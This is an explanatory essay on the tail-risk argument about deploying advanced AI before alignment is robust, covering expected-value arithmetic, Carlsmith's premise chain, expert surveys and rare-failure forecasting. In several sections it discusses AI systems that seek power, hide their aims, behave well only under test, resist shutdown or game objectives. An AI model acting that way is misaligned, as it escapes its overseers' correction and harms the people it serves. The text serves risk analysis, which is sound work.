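# Tail risk from deploying advanced AI without robust alignment: how the argument is built and tested

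## The argument and its parts

The tail-risk argument is about whether to deploy a very capable AI system before anyone has a dependable way to keep its behaviour acceptable. People who make the argument can accept that the system will probably do no great harm and that its ordinary benefits will be large. They hold that even a small chance of catastrophe may outweigh those benefits because the loss would be so great. A city uses similar reasoning when it pays for a flood barrier against a storm that will probably not come this decade.

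Some researchers think the danger is large. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, too high to count as a tail risk. The tail-risk argument is most relevant to people with much lower estimates, who might otherwise take a low probability as a reason to go ahead with deployment.

### The terms

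Deployment means putting a model to real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) links the term to making a system available to users, but it also has to cover use inside the company that built the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that participants from 13 countries discussed in May of that year, developers already automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work with AI. A badly behaved model could therefore do harm before it is released to customers.

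An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give some harmless examples. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but when researchers moved the coin, they found that the program was simply heading right. Such failures have done little harm so far because people could switch the systems off or change their training. Shulman and Thornley expect that to change once AI systems understand and act in the wider world.

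Researchers disagree about what alignment is. The Singapore glossary defines it as the work of making or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and warns that other writers use non-equivalent definitions. Bengio and colleagues define it as a tendency of the system itself, and leave open whether the relevant intentions are those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A risk argument needs the second definition, because the harm depends on what the system does rather than on how hard its makers tried to align it.

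A robust alignment mechanism is a method that keeps a system's behaviour acceptable even in rare, new or high-stakes situations, and that comes with evidence that it does so. Good average behaviour is not enough. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center explains that developers typically train for average performance, which can leave the probability of rare and disastrous behaviour more or less uncontrolled. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Testers can search for project descriptions that prompt such a proposal, and the developer can train the assistant until those descriptions no longer do. An assistant that passes these tests may still pose a risk that nobody has measured, because the bad inputs may be so rare that billions of trials find none, and a system intelligent enough to suspect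 a test could behave well only during the test.

That leftover danger is a tail risk, meaning the part of a risk that comes from unlikely but very severe outcomes. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 and applies it to AI.

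Expected value puts likely and unlikely outcomes on one scale. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in 100 of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, though no ticket pays $5. Similarly, a measure with one chance in 1,000 of saving 8 billion people saves 8 million in expectation, though it will actually save either everyone or no one.

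### The premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Deploying advanced AI without a robust alignment mechanism carries some probability of catastrophe.
2. The loss in such a catastrophe would be vast.
3. An available alternative would lower that probability.
4. The expected loss that the alternative avoids is greater than the cost of the alternative.
5. We should choose the option with the highest expected value.

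If all five hold, the alternative is better than deploying now. It may not be the best option, since another might avoid the same loss while giving up less.

Read literally, the first premise requires only that the risk be greater than zero. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems. A probability of zero is therefore hard to defend, but the later premises need a specific figure, which this evidence does not provide. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace one route in which a first failure spreads, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. They insist that each step needs its own argument, and they give no overall probability.

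"Catastrophe" in the second premise covers several outcomes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term course of events. Disempowered people might stay alive and even prosper, in which case counting only deaths would put the loss at zero. Anyone who states the argument therefore has to say which outcome they mean and what they are counting.

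The alternative may be a delay, a restricted release, more safety research before launch, or a treaty such as the one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. The decision-maker has to be able to carry it out, and it has to reduce the risk. A company that holds back while its rivals race ahead may barely reduce the risk to the world.

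The last premise is a rule of choice that philosophers call expected utility theory, where "utility" measures how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". According to the encyclopedia's 2022 companion entry of the same title, which covers rival theories, expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally but faces four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to measure on a single scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

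### Why the risk reduction decides

Write E for the event of a catastrophe and L for the loss it causes, so that L is zero if no catastrophe happens. Then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L given E]

where E with square brackets stands for expected value. In words, the expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the average loss if one occurs.

Now compare two options. Deploying now carries a probability p₀ of catastrophe and the alternative carries p₁, while the loss V in a catastrophe is the same either way. The alternative avoids an expected loss of (p₀ − p₁) × V. If it costs C, counting the benefits that people forgo, it comes out ahead when

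(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

and the two options tie when the risk reduction, p₀ − p₁, equals C ÷ V. That is the break-even probability.

Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that delaying the deployment of an advanced AI system by a year costs the world $1 trillion and cuts the risk of human extinction from 1.0% to 0.9%. If the lives of the eight billion people now alive are valued at $1.25 million each, the loss from extinction would be $10,000 trillion.

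| Illustrative figures | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 72 million |
| Expected loss from extinction | $100 trillion | $90 trillion |
| Cost of waiting | none | $1 trillion |

Delaying deployment would save an expected 8 million lives, valued at $10 trillion, at a cost of $1 trillion. The delay would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is the $1 trillion cost divided by the potential loss of $10,000 trillion. It would therefore still be worthwhile if its benefit were only a little over a tenth of what its supporters claim.

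In this invented case, the value of waiting depends mainly on how much the delay reduces the risk, and the total risk of 1.0% matters surprisingly little. If the total were 0.15% and the delay cut it to 0.05%, waiting would still be worth $10 trillion. If the total were 20% and the delay had no effect, waiting would lose $1 trillion. On this arithmetic, someone who thinks doom is as likely as not, but that another year would change nothing, has no reason to pay for the delay. The total does limit the possible benefit, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. If the total were below 0.01%, even a delay that eliminated it would not be worth its cost.

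Some measures reduce the loss instead of the probability. Shulman and Thornley, for example, discuss refuges that would help civilization recover after a catastrophe. To evaluate such measures, the calculation has to let V differ between the options, as well as the probability.

### The argument in use

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, states the core of the argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, that is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". Gowers was writing in October 2026 about Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the same prize and announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman, who was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, admits that something like an international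 treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory, but he thinks the problem needs everyone who can help.

The calculation gives this figure only if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, so that the expected saving is a thousandth of a world population slightly above 8 billion. It is easy to misread 0.1% as a relative cut, which would lower a risk of 1% by one part in a thousand and save about 80,000 lives in expectation, a hundred times fewer.

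Gowers counts only people now alive and assigns no monetary value to their lives. He also leaves out the cost of reducing the risk, which hardly matters for a research institute but would matter a great deal for a worldwide delay. The rest of the argument depends on whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by as much as he supposes. His sentence gives no reason to think they can, and Gowers doesn't claim to know; he says he joined the institute's advisory panel because he was unsure how worried he should be.

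A low price can make even a modest-looking version of the argument depend on very small probabilities. If such an institute cost $100 million, another invented figure, it would break even at the values in the table above with a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can tell a chance that small from zero by looking at evidence.

### Two versions that people confuse

Gowers's sentence belongs to what can be called the living-people version of the argument, which counts the deaths of people alive now and works with probabilities of around 1%, or reductions of a tenth of that. Shulman and Thornley defend this version for governments, using the cost-benefit analysis that officials already apply to road safety. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge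 that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, and counting only American lives, they value that cut at $646 billion. They add that a measure achieving the same reduction for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth funding for a coalition of countries that shared the cost.

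The vast-future version counts everyone who might ever live if humanity survives. This makes the loss so large that tiny probabilities are enough to support the argument. On Nick Bostrom's figures, cutting the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. If future people make the loss in the invented case a million times bigger, the break-even risk reduction for the same year of delay falls from one chance in 10,000 to one in 10 billion.

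The version of the argument a person needs depends on the probability they start from. In *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew puts the probability of doom at only a few percent and considers that ample reason to do more. A commenter there guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. Eliminating a risk that small would save 800 lives in expectation. In the invented case, those lives are worth $1 billion and the delay costs $1 trillion, so the delay could be defended only by counting the value of a vast future.

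Critics sometimes address a different version of the argument from the one being made. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, put the maximum stakes at all human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. The warnings then in the news did not depend on stakes that large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and at those odds the lives of people now alive are enough to support the argument.

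Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to Hubinger's number itself. She argues that estimates of this kind, known informally as p(doom), have no data behind them, and that the percentage makes a wild claim look scientific. This is a serious objection to the living-people version, which depends on roughly how large the risk reduction is. In the invented case, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points justifies the delay and one of 0.005 does not. Shulman and Thornley partly answer the objection by saying that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. That helps when the margin is tenfold, as it is in the table, but much less when it is small.

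The vast-future version still holds after a tenfold error, but it faces objections that the living-people version avoids. It assumes that it would be an enormous moral loss in itself if later generations were never born, and Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject this. They also think it proves too much, since it implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that its supporters have inflated the value of reducing the risk. The vast-future version also invites comparison with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which expected value seems to favor acting on an absurdly unlikely promise of a vast reward.

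*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, observes that in a standard risk assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. The expected loss is then infinite whether the chance of catastrophe is 1.0% or 0.9%, so the calculation gives no reason to wait rather than deploy, even if waiting would lower the chance.

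Doubts about the first premise affect both versions of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. A large enough drop in the probability of catastrophe defeats the living-people version. The vast-future version can still hold in principle, but only by relying on ever smaller probabilities. Both versions fail if the alternative leaves the risk unchanged, and if a delay in fact raised the risk, counting a vast future would make the delay look worse by the same enormous factor.

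## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

The argument's first premise requires a probability of AI catastrophe, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Researchers have two main alternatives. They can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply, or they can ask informed people for an estimate. Both methods usually produce a figure for total risk, but the argument depends on how much that risk can be reduced, which is at most the total.

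### Multiplying a chain of premises

A much-cited example of the first method is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He argues that they would by default have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals, and he estimates the chance that this ends in existential catastrophe by 2070.

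| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
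| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates, for the third and fifth premises, lower the product most. On the third, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, and regulation, liability and public anger to deter companies from deploying doubtful ones. But a system might hide its aims, or a company might knowingly take the risk to keep up with its rivals. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world. Humanity might contain the problem at that stage, though he thinks things would already look dire.

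In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%, without giving new figures for each premise. Modest increases in the premises are enough to produce a change of that size. For example, raising both 40% figures to 57% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

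The number of steps can also change the estimate, even without new evidence about AI. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Suppose someone splits Carlsmith's fifth premise into four: the systems evade detection, resist shutdown, spread faster than governments respond, and leave humanity unable to recover. If each gets an illustrative probability of 80%, the four multiply to 41%, and Carlsmith's total barely changes. If each gets 70% instead, which sounds only slightly less pessimistic, they multiply to 24%, and the total falls from 5.1% to 3.1%.

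It is also hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and people who fail to do so set the later probabilities too low. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, safeguards have evidently failed, and a further failure is more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 65% probability if the first three hold. A reader who judged it in isolation might say 30%, and that error alone would cut the total to 2.4%.

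Carlsmith tried to check for these effects with a shorter argument of three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%. He doesn't think the check helps much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. A short argument can also mislead, because some disasters require several things to go wrong together and a short argument can hide this.

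Leaving out other routes to disaster also biases the total downwards. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, a developer might build such systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives to do so were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish routes that begin with misaligned systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because these factors matter differently on each route. Suppose three independent routes carry risks of 5%, 3% and 2%, again invented figures. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 9.7%, nearly double the figure for the first route alone.

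Anyone who argues for waiting until alignment is robust, though, should count only the routes to catastrophe that robust alignment would close. Some routes might stay open however well developers solved alignment, and including them would overstate how much risk the delay would prevent.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might come through. AI might never become powerful enough to threaten us, because the science is too hard. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. If these are the only ways to survive, then

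P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the probability that one of the four fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

A person who gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance gets a risk of doom of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates for any single story differ only ninefold.

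Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonable. Talent and money are flowing into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need the whole world to agree, even though each country could gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful systems would probably come into conflict with us over resources and our attempts to control them. Oversight would have to keep up with every jump in capability. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to put the risk below 5%.

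The paper's estimate is large partly because of its definitions. "Doom" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, and the period is a few thousand years, long enough for even rare lapses in oversight to add up. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system next year needs an estimate for a much shorter period.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on the paper, thinks it partly neglects the possibility that many powerful, misaligned AI systems might hold one another in check, so that no single system could take over, much as no single human can. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that the label makes no difference if people did not have the scenario in mind when they chose the probability. Overlooking a survival story raises the estimate of catastrophe, just as overlooking a route to disaster lowers an estimate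 based on a premise chain. He therefore takes survival stories to give an upper bound and premise chains a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The two estimates can bracket the risk only if their input probabilities are sound, since a chain with inflated premises can overshoot. They must also cover the same outcome and period, so Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and a 6.25% risk over thousands of years cannot serve as bounds on a single risk. The way the argument is divided into questions also affects the result a good deal. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, 12.5% from his three-premise version, and 6.25% from the four survival stories.

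When every step is uncertain, it is also unclear which single figure should represent the whole range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Decisions based on expected value, however, depend on the mean. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 12%. The risk is probably 0.1%, yet the overall chance of catastrophe is about 4.9%, almost all of it from the 12% case.

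### Asking experts

Surveys rely on other people's judgement instead of the explicit steps. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of the extinction question, and published the results in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) exchanged arguments and forecasts. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller exercise in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI worked through the question together.

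For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers that the institute's standing panel of AI experts submitted in May and June 2026.

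| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| "Concerned" group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
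| "Skeptical" group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Within 5 years | Mean 21.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

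The highest figure in the table is for the mildest outcome. The Delphi threshold of $100 billion is lower than the $160 billion that Carlsmith gives as the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so an expert could put "catastrophe" at 20% and still think extinction almost impossible. The 2026 panel's estimates depended heavily on the threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

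The Delphi experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and adding them together would be a mistake because the kinds of risk overlap. When the experts assumed that organisations adopted pragmatic safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. This comparison is more useful for the tail-risk argument because it gives a rough estimate of how much risk an alternative would remove, but it concerns far smaller disasters than extinction.

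The gap between slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel looks like another such judgement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. Delaying one deployment for a year would not remove that difference in capability.

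Wording also changes the answers within a single survey. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The lower figure matches a version of the question, described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that asked people to assume AI would come to outperform humans at every task. The version in the table asked about "future AI advances" in general, and 1,321 people answered it. Their mean was three times their median because a minority gave very high figures. The mean is the better summary if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is better if the extreme answers are careless. Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed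 the results as coming soon.

Survey teams can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute first described its expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*. It revised the report announced there after readers objected that the report had presented predictions of how the panel would later judge AI progress as if they were probabilities.

Who chooses to answer matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of Grace's question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in Grace's survey. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of a similar echo chamber,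 in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by leading proponents of those ideas and then poll them. Carlsmith admits to the same problem, since most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

Even disagreement this wide can leave some decisions unchanged. In the invented case, a year's delay removed a tenth of the total risk. If everything in that example except the size of the risk stays the same, the delay is worth $200 trillion on the concerned group's estimate of 20%, $30 trillion on the tournament experts' 3%, $3.8 trillion on the superforecasters' 0.38% and $1.2 trillion on the skeptical group's 0.12%. All four values exceed the $1 trillion cost. If the delay removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth less than its cost on the skeptical group's estimate but still more on the other three. These illustrative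 sums treat every existential catastrophe as extinction and assume that one year's delay can affect all the risk up to 2100.

Individuals have also estimated the danger. Irving's estimate is about 50%, and in September 2026 Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' in the next 10 years*. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. Earlier, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had given a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 10–25% chance of something going very badly wrong for civilisation.

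These are statements of belief from people who build the systems or have studied them for years, so their level of worry is worth knowing. But the estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would not give the probability of any definite event.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives a fuller version of Shendruk's complaint that such percentages make a wild claim look scientific. An insurer can price a driver's risk because millions of similar drivers have been on the road. AI catastrophe has no such reference class, and people disagree about which past events, if any, resemble it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, even without many past strikes, but no tested theory predicts how people and advanced AI systems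 will affect each other. Estimates therefore rest on the judgement of forecasters, none of whom has a record of success with events like this one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance takes a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% takes a penalty of 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first forecast implies a hundred times as many expected deaths. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a warning that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus are probably too optimistic because forecasters can predict survival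 without any risk of losing points.

Forecasters' accuracy on shorter-term questions has so far not helped to decide whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well overall, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. This does not prove that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, but since forecasters agree that faster progress means more risk,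 it is a reason to treat the 2022 risk estimates as out of date.

The objection applies more strongly to some steps than to others. People can observe and measure progress toward Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns what AI will be able to do, and companies now publish reports on how their latest models behave. Evidence is thinnest for his fifth premise, that costly failures would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and the overall probability is no more reliable than the estimate for that step.

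The usual reply is that nobody can avoid relying on a probability, stated or not. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its final launch without large statistical trials to support them. Doing nothing is also a choice, so a decision is unavoidable, and rough expert estimates may be the only guide available. Carlsmith similarly holds that our actions express "bets" about the future even if we never make a forecast. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others see later who was right about AI progress, which is much harder with a phrase like "significant risk".

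The reply supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose an official allows deployment in the invented case while accepting all its other figures and the rule of maximising expected value. That official is acting as if waiting would cut the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, even without writing a number down. But the choice implies only this upper limit, so it is as consistent with a reduction of 0.009 percentage points as with zero. An official who approved deployment might instead doubt the value placed on the loss, or reject the rule. The reply also doesn't make 5% a better estimate than 0.1%. Whoever proposes the delay still has to give evidence that it would reduce the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points.

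Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible advice for cheap measures, but it does not settle whether to accept a delay costing $1 trillion, which is worth the money only if the risk is towards the high end of the range. Someone who distrusts an estimate that the risk is large has as much reason to distrust an estimate that it is negligible.

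More surveys of the same kind would not help much with that choice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds existing analyses of AI catastrophe difficult to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies, and notes that they usually express uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. Most of the figures above describe the whole world's risk over decades. Almost none of the people who supplied them were asked how much a particular delay to a particular system would lower their estimate.

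## Estimating the risk from one particular model

A developer assessing one particular model has an advantage over forecasters because it can run the model as many times as its budget allows and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but the tail-risk argument concerns rare ones, so developers have to extrapolate from what they have seen and, past a certain point, rely on argument.

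### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a tester puts n queries to a model and sees no failures. If each query independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore treat 3 ÷ n as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

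A million tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. At a billion queries a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 trillion.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests do little to distinguish these possibilities. The chance of a million clean results is 37% if the failure rate is one in a million and 90% if it is one in ten million. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should be only 71% confident in the lower one after seeing the results.

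Real test sets are much smaller than a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the typical size at hundreds to thousands, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A model that passes all 1,000 test queries could still fail three million times in every billion. Most of those failures would be single bad answers with no lasting effect, but the test bounds only how often the model fails, not how much harm the worst failures could do.

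### Forecasting the worst query

Testers usually put each query to a model once and record a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A query that passed its single test may have an elicitation probability of 0.3%. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the team tries to predict the highest value that deployment will produce.

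1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no ceiling, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that under fairly general conditions the top of the distribution will follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which log S is close to a straight line, aψ + b.
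4. Fit a and b to those ten points by ordinary least squares.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries in deployment. At that point S is 1/n, so the score is −(log n + b) ÷ a.
6. Convert that score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

On this pattern, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

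| Number of queries (illustrative) | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

A tester who put those 1,000 queries to the model once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the last row depends heavily on the slope. If the exponent shrank by 20% at each step, the worst of a billion queries would have a probability of one in 37. If it shrank by 30%, the probability would be one in five.

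The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is bad. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

To check a forecast, the researchers also had to generate the larger set of queries it covered. For misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For misaligned behaviour, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that fit a model to a particular job. The researchers tested whether any of these prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that gained it power, kept it running or moved its data elsewhere. They compared their method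 with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misalignment: share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

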